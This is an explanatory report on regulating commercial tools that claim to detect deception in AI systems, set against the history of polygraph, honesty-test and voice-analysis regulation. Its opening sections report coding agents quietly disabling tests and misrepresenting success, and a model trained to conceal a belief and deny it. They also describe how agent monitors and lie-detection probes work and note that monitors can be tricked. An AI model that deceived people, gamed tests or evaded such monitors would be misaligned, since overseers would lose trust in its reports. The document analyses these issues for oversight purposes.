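# How regulators should treat commercial claims about detecting deception in AI systems

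## What is sold as AI deception detection

An AI deception detector is a tool that, according to its seller, shows whether an AI system is stating something it believes to be false or hiding what it is doing. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which produce text, and AI agents, which are language models that can also run commands, edit files, send messages and use other software. A coding agent can take hundreds of such actions in one session, more than its owner will read. Begeek's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French technology press, described a new market responding to that problem, in which companies sell AI systems that monitor and block other AI systems. It warned that the monitoring systems can also be tricked.

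Companies in this market sell trust scores, letter grades, audits and certificates as well as detectors, and they advertise nearly all of them in the language of trust and safety. A few of these products claim to find deception, but many claim something narrower, and it can take some reading to tell which is which. The difference matters to a regulator because it determines what the seller has promised and what evidence would support that promise.

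### What it means for a model to deceive

Researchers mostly use a narrow definition of lying, in which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts this definition from earlier work. All three researchers are at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, as everyday usage normally does, but it does require that the model "knows" the truth when it makes the statement, not merely in some other conversation.

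Researchers cannot read a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from its behaviour. For one of their test sets, Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral instruction, and took the correct answers as evidence of what the model believed. If the model then answered one of these questions wrongly when instructed to lie, they counted that answer as a lie.

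Their example of the difficulty is a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which could produce the same sentence for three different reasons. The model may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, in which case it is mistaken. Or it may have learned to produce those words after that question, with no belief behind them.

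The same difference separates lying from hallucination, in which a model produces fabricated or unsupported statements. A fact-checking tool can catch a hallucination without assessing what the model believed. SecurityBrief reported in 2026 on one such product, TrustScale's Argus, which flags unsupported claims in AI-generated text and shows the evidence for and against them. Such a tool will also catch some lies, since lies are false statements, but it can't distinguish them from errors.

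Cooney and colleagues trained one model to hold a hidden belief that its user is a woman, and its behavior is a clear case of deception. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and chooses feminine verb endings. When a user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny knowing, then replies that it has no such information.

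An AI system can also deceive without saying anything false. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real sessions with coding agents, describes agents that reasoned they should not disable a software test and then quietly disabled it. An agent that does this and doesn't tell its user has concealed something, even if everything it wrote was true. A detector built only to find lies could miss this, so the definition at the start of this section covers concealment as well as false statements.

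Alignment verification is the claim that a test or certificate shows an AI system to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its operators intend. Even a deception detector that never made a mistake could not establish this, because a model can be honest without being aligned. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but is too little aware of them to report them, even if it answers every question truthfully. Such a model would pass a perfect lie detector, as would a model that openly announced it was going to ignore an instruction.

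### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest product to build is a transcript judge, an AI model that reads and rates the output of the model whose honesty is in question (the subject model). The judge takes in the subject model's answers, its log of actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and produces a score, usually with an explanation. The seller doesn't need access to the subject model's internals, so the method can be used on any system whose records the customer can supply.

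Apollo Research's *Watcher* is a commercial monitor for coding agents. According to its technical guide, fixed rules first decide the easy cases, such as letting an agent read a file. A small, fast AI model then scores the remaining actions and passes any it cannot confidently approve to a larger model that sees more of the transcript. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the scores at which Watcher blocks an action or refers it to a person. Separate monitors periodically review longer stretches of the session for patterns that no single action would reveal. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, a 2026 product announcement, the rules decide 55% of actions in the company's own traffic, about 6% reach the larger model, and Watcher blocks fewer than one in a thousand.

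An activation probe works on different material. As a language model runs, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it handles. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, gives a recipe. The researchers show the model a true sentence, such as one about the blue whale being the largest animal, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They collect the activations from many such pairs and fit a direction, *w*, that separates the honest set from the dishonest set. To score a new response of *T* tokens they project the activations *a* at each token onto that direction and take the average:

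score = (1/*T*) × (*w*·*a*₁ + *w*·*a*₂ + … + *w*·*a*_T)

The probe flags the response if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so in practice the model's developer must cooperate or have published the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

Some detectors question the subject model after it gives the suspect answer. Cooney and colleagues describe a method that Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which the tester asks a series of unrelated yes/no questions and feeds the probabilities the model gives to each possible reply into a classifier. The replies need not be informative, because the classifier has learned that the pattern of probabilities tends to differ after a lie. Cooney and colleagues add a variant in which the tester asks the model whether it lied and a probe reads the activations at that point, so the verdict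 does not depend on the model's answer.

Behavioural test batteries assess a whole model, often before release, by putting it through many staged situations and reporting what it does. Apollo Research says it runs such evaluations "to detect strategic deception", along with evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a more modest battery, AgentTrust, which compares an agent's conduct with a declared list of its abilities. When a user asks a weather agent about Tokyo and it replies from memory without consulting the live weather service, AgentTrust records a violation. The user may well be misled, but the test shows only that the agent departed from its declaration.

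Trust scores combine several inputs into a number or a grade, and the inputs differ from one score to another. In AgentTrust, one use of an undeclared tool sets the whole score to zero. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses test prompts and reviews of developers' documentation to grade more than 40 models from A to F on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, but not on honesty. Collibra's *AI trust score*, part of a product for keeping records about AI systems, changes within seconds when an employee links a related record or completes an assessment, so it can rise without any change in how the AI system behaves.

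In a certification audit, an outside assessor checks a system and the company's procedures around it against a published list of requirements. The company then receives a report, a certificate with an expiry date and usually a badge for its website.

### Which sellers claim to detect deception

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which helps in interpreting advertisements. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it picks up only something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support a confident statement about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach of current methods.

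Of the sellers discussed here, Apollo Research makes the most direct claim. The company studies scheming, its word for an AI system pursuing its own goals while appearing aligned. In February, its *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced that Watcher would detect "more than twenty distinct failure modes", including deception. According to the later technical guide, the default security monitor scores nine dimensions, which include leaked credentials, insecure code and unauthorised software but not deception. Other monitors look for agents that claim to have finished without checking their work, which is close to deception but may equally be carelessness.

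Apollo Research announced that Watcher Live "catches 93% of high-severity failures", with false positives on fewer than 1% of harmless actions. It measured this on 1,965 actions from 900 sessions, after inserting failures of a chosen severity into records of real work. Severity means the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. Signs of deception can raise the score, as can a deleted database, and an agent that is plausibly deceptive or evasive rates an 8. Apollo left a model's overclaiming about its research out of the threats that Watcher Live must block, which is reasonable because someone can catch it a few minutes later without harm. Apollo correctly presents the 93% as a detection rate for dangerous actions, but a hurried buyer who had read the February announcement could mistake it for a rate of catching lies.

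AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers deception as one of several kinds of harmful output. The text of the standard that accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation* of July 2026 requires safeguards against harmful outputs, including deception, bias, offensive content, risky advice and angry or distressed replies. It also requires outside experts to test for these outputs at least every three months. Neither requirement refers to what the model believes. For deception, an AIUC-1 certificate is therefore evidence that a company has safeguards against deceptive output and that testers have tried to provoke it. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which Limebear wrote for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, a certificate holder, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories.

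BSI, the British standards body, audits companies for the scheme. Its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, says certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety". The two statements are compatible, but they would give a reader rather different expectations. AIUC also advised the Board to prefer records of what an agent did over its written reasoning, which may not reflect the steps the model took. The same caution applies to any transcript judge that relies on such reasoning.

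Vijil, a startup that tests and defends AI agents, claims something narrower. Its trust score reflects both an agent's test results and the level of defences its owner has installed (SiliconANGLE, *Agentic resiliency startup Vijil raises $17M to safeguard AI agents continuously*, 2025). The product is described in terms of character. In a 2025 profile by the software company ngrok, Vijil's chief executive defines trust as expecting "the reward of delegation to exceed the risk of betrayal". But the built-in tests measure reliability, resistance to attack, and whether the agent limits the damage when it fails, so an agent could do well on all of them and still misreport its work.

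Goodfire sells interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. On *Large Language Models*, its page for prospective customers, the company offers to "Predict failures before deployment" and reports that using probes as a training signal cut hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B model by 58%. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire added monitoring of models in use to what it offers. The probes are the same sort that researchers train to detect lies, but the advertised result concerns hallucinations, and a regulator should not treat it as a claim about lying.

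### Who relies on the result

The main buyers are businesses. Apollo markets Watcher to the security and engineering teams of companies that run coding agents, and says it already monitors trillions of tokens a month. Certificates are aimed at a different audience. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, another certificate holder, calls the certificate a trust signal for enterprise buyers, security reviewers, boards, regulators and procurement teams.

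Insurers use test results to set terms. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported AIUC's plan to combine a standard, audits and liability cover, with prices that reflect how safe the audited system is. AIUC's chief executive compared this to the discount a driver gets for airbags. AIUC runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. AI developers also commission tests of their own products. Apollo Research, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. Testing companies also address regulators, as AIUC did in its submission to the Financial Stability Board.

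Members of the public usually rely on these results without knowing it. ElevenLabs says that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, obtained AIUC-1 certification for the voice agent that answers its enquiries. A caller to that agent has no contract with the certifier and will probably never see the audit report. People further from the test see less detail. The engineer sees a score, an explanation and the transcript, the purchasing department may see a report, and the customer sees at most a badge.

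### Reading an accuracy figure

Sellers and researchers describe accuracy with a few measures, which one small table can define. Suppose a detector examines 100 answers, of which 10 are deceptive and 90 are honest. To fill in the table, the tester must know independently which are which. This knowledge is called the ground truth.

| | Detector flags | Detector clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
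| Honest answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of deceptive answers that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Technical documents also call it the true positive rate or recall. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of honest answers that the detector flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flagged every answer would have a perfect detection rate.

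Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% in the table. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90%, because 90 of the 100 answers are honest. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of deceptive answers flagged and the share of honest answers cleared. Here it is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. The detector that never flags anything gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

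Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an answer is flagged. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The table allows 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs; if the deceptive answer has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 810/900 = 0.90. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not give the number of false alarms a customer will see at the threshold in use.

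The base rate is how common deception is among the cases the detector examines. It is 10% in the table but may be much lower in real use. Transluce, for example, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 coding-agent sessions. The base rate depends on where the detector is used, so a seller's test cannot establish it for every customer. It also affects how much anyone should trust a flag. In the table, 9 of the 17 flags fall on honest answers, and that share grows as deception becomes rarer if the detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

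### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can set rules on claims, evidence and uses. Rules on claims govern what a seller may say, such as whether it may advertise "deception detection" based on a test for something else. Rules on evidence govern what the seller must have before making a claim, including the test cases, ground truth and threshold behind a published rate, and who may inspect them. Rules on uses govern which decisions may rely on a detector's output, such as whether to release a model, how to price an insurance policy or whether a supervisor should accept a certificate.

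A regulator can often enforce a rule on claims by comparing an advertisement with the seller's own technical documents, as with the 93% figure above. To enforce a rule on evidence, the regulator needs staff or outside experts who can judge whether a test was sound. The regulator can restrict use while a detector's accuracy is still unknown, but the restriction also binds sellers whose products work.

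## How governments restricted the polygraph

The best-documented attempt to restrict a commercial lie detector is the United States' restriction of the polygraph. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and the electrical conductance of the skin while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the person's reactions to different questions to infer whether they lied. In the 1980s private employers gave most of the polygraph tests in the United States, usually to job applicants. In 1988 Congress made most of those tests illegal. It did not ban the sale of polygraphs, and police forces and government agencies continued to use them.

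### The evidence before Congress

The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources estimated in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) that more than two million polygraph tests were given each year. It estimated that about 70% screened job applicants, 15% were random checks on existing staff, and only 15% were part of investigations into particular incidents. Private employers gave 90% of all tests, according to an official estimate reported in the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests*.

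Most employers used the relevant/irrelevant technique, in which the examiner mixes relevant questions with neutral ones and treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of lying. Police investigating a crime more often used the control question technique, which compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to deliberately vague questions about misdeeds that almost everyone has committed. An innocent person is expected to worry more about the vague questions, and a guilty person more about the crime. With either technique, the polygraph measures only arousal. The Senate committee found no evidence that the changes it records are unique to deception, since anger, fear or embarrassment can produce the same changes.

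The most careful review available to Congress was *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency. A House committee had requested it out of concern about plans to expand polygraph testing of federal employees. The review examined ten field studies, which used real criminal cases, and fourteen simulations, all of the control question technique. Their average results were as follows, with inconclusive tests making up the remainder.

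| | Field studies | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people judged deceptive | 86.3% | 63.7% |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Innocent people judged truthful | 76.0% | 57.9% |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 19.1% | 14.1% |

If inconclusive tests count as errors, as the agency thought they should, these averages give a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.81 in the field and 0.61 in simulations. Results varied very widely between studies. Examiners cleared 94.1% of the innocent in one field study and 12.5% in another. The agency declined to give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy. It concluded that the control question technique did better than chance in criminal investigations, with error rates that "could be considered significant".

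The agency found almost no research on screening, which was what employers mostly used the polygraph for. It refused to apply results from criminal cases to screening, because in those cases police have already narrowed the suspects to a few people and know a good deal about the crime. It also warned that when few of the people tested are guilty, a large share of those who fail will be innocent.

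Many employers also rushed their tests. The defence lawyer F. Lee Bailey, a well-known advocate of the polygraph, told the Senate committee that a typical 15-minute workplace test did not deserve to be called an examination, and that a proper one would take several hours. One witness calculated that testing led employers to treat at least 400,000 honest workers a year as liars. The committee expected its bill to keep between 100,000 and 300,000 people from losing a job because of testing errors. Both estimates are rough because nobody had measured the error rate of ordinary workplace tests.

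Employers argued that the threat of a test deters theft and that a test lets an innocent employee clear their name, and the committee called both arguments plausible. Senator Bob Graham of Florida added that people moved in and out of his state so often that employers struggled to check applicants' backgrounds by other means, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*. But the committee had seen no evidence that businesses lost more to theft in states that already banned testing.

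Two senators on the committee objected to a federal law, though neither defended the polygraph's accuracy. Dan Quayle said that he did not believe the polygraph was valid but that Congress had no business supervising hiring. Strom Thurmond pointed out that 44 states already had laws on workplace testing and could keep improving them. The committee answered that employers easily evaded those laws. It had heard from a man who applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a test, and declined to take one. The company told him it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where the test would be mandatory, and he then took it in Maryland from a Virginia examiner.

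### What the 1988 Act prohibits

In the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, Congress defined lie detectors broadly to include polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used "for the purpose of rendering a diagnostic opinion" about whether an individual is honest. The definition doesn't depend on accuracy, so making a device more accurate doesn't exempt it from the Act. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources wanted the definition to cover devices that companies might market as lie detectors in the future. However, it doesn't cover tools that test an AI model, because it applies only to judgements about an individual's honesty.

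The Act's bans on using lie detectors apply only to employers. An employer may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. It also may not use, accept or ask about the results of a test that someone else has given, or dismiss, discipline or refuse to hire anyone for declining or failing a test. Ten states had previously forbidden employers to require a test but allowed them to ask for one, which gave little protection to people who needed the job. The federal ban on requests removed that distinction for most private employment.

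The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government as an employer. For intelligence or counterintelligence purposes, federal agencies may also test many people outside the civil service, including the staff of defence contractors, FBI contractors and companies working on the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes. The same exemption covers applicants to the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, and contractors with access to top-secret information. As of the U.S. Code published in February 2026, Congress had added the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to this exemption but had not changed the Act's definition of a lie detector.

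Private employers have three narrower exemptions. The Department of Labor explains in *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) that these allow polygraph tests but no other kind of lie detector.

Companies that supply armoured cars, security alarms or guards may test applicants who would protect such things as power stations, water supplies, public transport or cash. Companies licensed to make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to the drugs. They may also test a current employee during an investigation into misconduct involving the drugs, if the employee had access to the people or property concerned.

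The third exemption lets any private employer use the polygraph to investigate a specific loss, such as a theft or an act of sabotage. The employer may test only employees who had access to the property and whom it reasonably suspects of involvement. Before the test, it must give the employee a signed statement describing the loss, the employee's access and the grounds for suspicion.

Even under the investigation exemption, an employer may not punish an employee because of the polygraph chart, or for refusing the test, "without additional supporting evidence". But that evidence can include the access and suspicion that entitled the employer to request the test, as well as anything the employee admits while taking it. An employer that has met the conditions for a test may therefore already have all the supporting evidence the Act requires. The rule is looser for security and drug companies,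 which may rely on the chart or the refusal as long as it is not the sole basis for the decision.

### Conditions on the test, and penalties

Congress also regulated the examination itself. The employee must receive written notice of the time and place, with a reminder of the right to consult a lawyer or a representative before each phase. The examiner must explain the instruments in writing, disclose any cameras or two-way mirrors, and show the employee every question in advance. The examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sexual behaviour or trade unions. The employee can stop the test at any time. The examiner may not test an employee if a doctor has given written evidence of a condition that might distort the responses.

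Each test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may conduct no more than five in a day. Those two limits ended the 15-minute examination, even for employers with an exemption. Before acting on a result, the employer must interview the employee again and give the employee copies of the examiner's conclusion, the questions and the charted responses.

Examiners need a licence if their state requires one, and a bond or professional liability cover of at least $50,000. They must base their written opinion solely on the charts, make no recommendation about employment, and keep their records for three years. The Senate committee's bill would also have required, among other things, an approved training course and a six-month internship. Congress dropped both, so the federal requirements for examiners mostly concern financial cover and record-keeping.

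The examiner may disclose results only to the employee or a person the employee names, to the employer that asked for the test, and to a court or agency with a court order. The employer may pass an admission of a crime to a government agency, but nothing else from the test.

The Labor Department enforces the Act. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $10,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $26,262 per violation, according to *Civil money penalties* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The department would normally have raised the maximum again in 2026, but it explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the formula requires consumer price data for October 2025, which statisticians could not produce because government funding had lapsed. The law allows no substitute, so the 2025 maximum still applies.

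Employees can also sue within three years for reinstatement, promotion or lost pay, and an employer cannot use an employment contract to make them give up that right. Stricter state laws on lie detectors remain in force.

### Government employees

Critics have objected to the exemption for governments since before the Act passed. Quayle asked why the polygraph was reliable for a defence contractor but unreliable for a company that supplied anti-terrorist security to airports. His question was fair, since a nervous but honest person produces the same chart whoever the employer is.

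The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources gave several reasons for treating public and private employers differently. Public employees, unlike private ones, could already invoke the Constitution against their employer, and in 1987 the Texas Supreme Court had unanimously ruled on privacy grounds against a state agency's use of the polygraph. Most of the evidence of abuse came from private business. The committee also believed that the Defence Department tested under strict rules and never relied on a result without corroboration.

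These are reasons to think government agencies would use the test more carefully, but they do not make it more accurate. Some agencies hardly claimed that it was accurate. The National Security Agency told the Office of Technology Assessment that it did not classify people as truthful or deceptive, and that the most useful part of a session was what the person revealed before or after the test. The Office concluded that the agency seemed to be using the polygraph to encourage admissions. It had been asked only whether science supported the polygraph as a test of deception, not whether it was useful for obtaining admissions.

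### Written honesty tests

The Act's definition of a lie detector refers to devices, so employers can still give honesty tests on paper. The Labor Department made this explicit in its regulations. The text, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces it, excludes handwriting analysis and written or oral honesty tests, even if a machine scores them. The Senate committee had heard concerns about such tests but did not restrict them because it had received few complaints. Quayle thought this odd and was certain that the committee could have found complaints if it had looked.

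Employers quickly turned to written honesty tests after the polygraph ban. By 1990 some 6,000 organisations were giving up to 5 million of these tests a year, according to the legal publisher FindLaw. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) attributed part of the growth to the ban. Some tests included direct questions about theft, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others used questions about how often applicants blushed or made their beds to judge their honesty.

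Congress had asked the agency whether the tests could predict dishonest behaviour. The agency examined studies in which employers hired everyone who took a test and then waited to see who stole. The employers later caught between 1% and 6% of those who passed stealing, or slightly fewer. Between 73% and 97% of those who failed were not caught stealing either, which makes the low rate among those who passed less impressive. Depending on the test and the cut-off, between 30% and 60% of applicants failed, so an employer relying on a test would have to turn away many people who would probably have been honest employees.

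Test publishers replied that employers catch only a fraction of thieves, and that some of the apparently honest people who failed may have been stealing undetected. The objection is fair, but in making it the publishers admitted that the studies lacked a reliable ground truth, which leaves their own claims as hard to prove as their critics'. Publishers increasingly turned to broader measures such as lateness, absence and dismissal, which are easier to record but are not the same as dishonesty.

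The agency concluded that the research neither supported nor refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. Publishers' own researchers had done most of the studies, no independent team had repeated them, and the agency had to agree not to cite unpublished ones. It was particularly worried that a test that gives the same person the same wrong score every time could repeatedly keep that person out of work, whereas a biased interviewer may wrongly reject someone once.

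The industry disputed the report. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, called it misleading and said that leading experts in psychological measurement had found it scientifically flawed. A task force of the American Psychological Association took a more favourable view of the tests in 1991. Congress did not extend the Act to cover them.

### What the National Research Council found in 2003

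The government's own polygraph screening came under review after the Energy Department began testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories for signs of espionage. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science as part of the US National Academies, assessed the research for the department in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee found 194 separate studies, of which 57 met minimal scientific standards and provided usable figures. All 57 tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes.

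The committee concluded that, for people with no training in how to beat the test, polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, where a question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information may not have as clear an answer as whether they took a file home yesterday. An honest person can believe they are lying when they answer such a question. The committee was also concerned about countermeasures, since people can deliberately alter every reaction the instrument records, and trained spies have an especially strong reason to learn how.

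The committee judged from this evidence that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. A threshold low enough to catch most spies would also implicate hundreds or thousands of loyal employees for each spy. The committee accepted that testing might deter misconduct and draw out admissions, but those effects depend on people believing the test works, and officials who believe it too may relax other precautions. It advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee.

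The Energy Department kept the polygraph but narrowed its use. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described a new "specific-cause" standard, under which the department would test people only on listed grounds, such as an investigation of a particular incident or selection for a random counterintelligence evaluation. The department expected this to reduce the number of tests significantly.

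### Why confessions make poor ground truth

Field studies are appealing because the suspects are real and have something to lose, but it is hard to find out afterwards who was guilty. Researchers have often relied on confessions, counting a suspect as guilty if the suspect confessed and as innocent if someone else did. The National Research Council concluded that this probably makes the polygraph look more accurate than it is, because the test result affects who confesses.

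The error can be large. Suppose police test 100 guilty suspects with an instrument no better than a coin toss, and 50 fail. Examiners press those 50 to confess, and 20 do. The 50 who passed go home, and none of them confesses. A researcher who later collects every case with a confession will find 20 guilty suspects, all of whom failed the test. The detection rate will appear to be 100%, although it was actually 50%.

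Studies can underestimate the false alarm rate in a similar way. If an innocent suspect fails the test, the police may stop looking for anyone else, and the real culprit may never confess. The researcher then has no proof that the suspect was innocent, so the study leaves out the false alarm. Rescoring the charts without knowing the outcome does not help, because the scorer never sees the missing cases.

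The remedy is to establish the truth by a method that the test cannot influence. The committee sketched a study in which examiners would file the results away without acting on them, while investigators used the same methods for everyone to determine who had lied. It found no such field experiment in the polygraph literature. Agencies that trust the test are reluctant to ignore its results, and an independent way of finding the truth may be expensive or unavailable.

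### The profession's reply

Polygraph examiners dispute the more pessimistic readings of this evidence. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the main professional body, published a survey of research on the techniques it considers validated. The association estimated accuracy at about 89% for tests on a single issue and about 85% for tests that cover several, as screening tests usually do. Those figures exclude inconclusive results, which the Office of Technology Assessment had counted as errors. Examiners also cite their long experience of tests that produced confessions and solved cases, although this is evidence of usefulness more than of accuracy.

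In the 2003 report, the committee measured the polygraph's accuracy by AUROC, which reflects how well a test ranks liars above truthful people. The median AUROC was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies, and the committee thought even these figures were almost certainly too high for real use. Some proponents have cited the report to support claims that the polygraph is at least 90% accurate, but this misreads the statistic, because an AUROC is not the share of a test's verdicts that are right.

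The survey is extensive, but it comes from a professional body with an interest in the result. The National Research Council had recommended that a substantial part of future research go to organisations that neither use the techniques nor train people in them.

### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysers are supposed to detect lying from small changes in the voice. They need no sensors on the body, so they can work over the telephone or on a recording. Under the US regulations, any system that uses voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector, even if nobody gives an opinion about honesty. Since the Act's private-sector exemptions allow only polygraphs, a private employer cannot use a voice analyser even to investigate a theft.

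The US National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, funded a test of two voice stress analysis products in an Oklahoma jail. Kelly Damphousse and colleagues reported the results in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007). They asked 319 recent arrestees whether they had used any of several drugs lately, then checked the answers against urine samples. This avoided the confession problem because the voice software's output could not affect the urine results.

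On average, the two programs flagged 15% of those who lied about their drug use and 8.5% of those who told the truth. Their balanced accuracy was about 0.53, little better than chance. A seller could have quoted only the second figure and truthfully advertised that the product cleared more than nine in ten honest people.

The researchers also found that only 14% of the arrestees lied, compared with about 40% in an earlier survey done in the same jail without the equipment. People apparently told the truth more often because they thought the machine would catch them lying. That may explain why some police officers are convinced the machine works. The effect would presumably fade once suspects learned how little it could do.

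From 2007 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions paid for local councils to run benefit claimants' calls through voice analysis software, and staff made further checks on callers it marked as high risk. The Guardian reported in 2009 that the software had failed to work in four of the first seven trials of the £2.4 million programme. In 2010 the department decided that the evidence was not compelling enough to justify adopting the software.

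The decision bound only the department. In 2014 the Guardian reported that 24 councils had used or considered using the software, some through contractors. It is useful for a public body to test a product and decline to buy it, but other buyers can ignore the result.

### Courts and offenders on licence

American courts have mostly kept polygraph results away from juries. The Supreme Court considered one such exclusion in United States v. Scheffer (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant for Air Force investigators, denied using drugs during a polygraph test, and the examiner found no sign of deception. A urine sample then tested positive for methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result at his court-martial, but a military rule of evidence barred all polygraph results.

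In United States v. Scheffer (1998), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a military rule banning polygraph evidence did not violate a defendant's right to present a defence. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable", citing accuracy estimates that ranged from 87% down to about 50%. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the eight justices in the majority, doubted that a complete ban was wise. He also noted that the government was inconsistent in relying on polygraphs for vital security decisions while calling them too unreliable for court. The ruling allows courts to exclude polygraph evidence but does not require them to. Most states exclude it or admit it only if both sides agree in advance, though New Mexico generally allows it.

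England and Wales use the polygraph to supervise convicted offenders. Under the Offender Management Act 2007, certain sexual offenders must take regular tests while on licence, that is, while serving the rest of their sentence in the community under conditions. Parliament extended the power to terrorist offenders in 2021 and provided for its use with domestic abusers.

The official case for testing rests on what offenders disclose. *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the United Kingdom* (Gannon et al., 2014) compared 332 sexual offenders who had to take polygraph tests with 303 who did not. Probation staff reported at least one relevant disclosure from 76.5% of the tested group and 51.2% of the others. The comparison shows that a testing programme leads offenders to disclose more. It was not designed to show how often the examiners' verdicts were right, and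 an offender who lies well and passes may receive less attention than one who took no test.

The law limits what officials can do with the results. In criminal proceedings against an offender, prosecutors may not use the offender's physiological reactions or anything the offender said during the session. This is stricter than the American employment law, under which an admission during a test can help justify a dismissal. Probation staff may still pass what they learn to the police, who can look for their own evidence. Officials cannot send an offender back to prison just for failing the test, but they can do so if the offender refuses to take it, tries to cheat, or reveals a breach of another licence condition.

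## How emotion recognition and automated honesty tests were restricted

Sellers of emotion recognition software claim that it can infer emotions such as anger, boredom or enthusiasm from a person's face, voice, posture or gaze, and some claim that it can also infer honesty. Unlike a polygraph, which requires an examiner to attach sensors to a person who knows about the test, the software needs only a camera or a microphone, so an employer can run it on thousands of applicants without meeting any of them. The European Union has banned emotion recognition in two settings and allowed it under conditions in others. In the United States, much of the pressure has come from a complaint to a regulator and from lawsuits under an old state law on lie detectors.

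### Whether a face shows what a person feels

Many of these products assume that particular facial movements express particular emotions, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who had started with differing views, reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

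Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only around 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A detector that treated every scowl as anger would therefore miss most anger and raise false alarms. The researchers concluded that no software, however sophisticated, can read a person's emotional state from facial movements alone, because the same movement means different things in different contexts.

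Even people trying to convey an emotion vary a good deal in their facial expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, a 2021 study, examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors made moderately consistent and distinctive facial movements only for fear, happiness and surprise.

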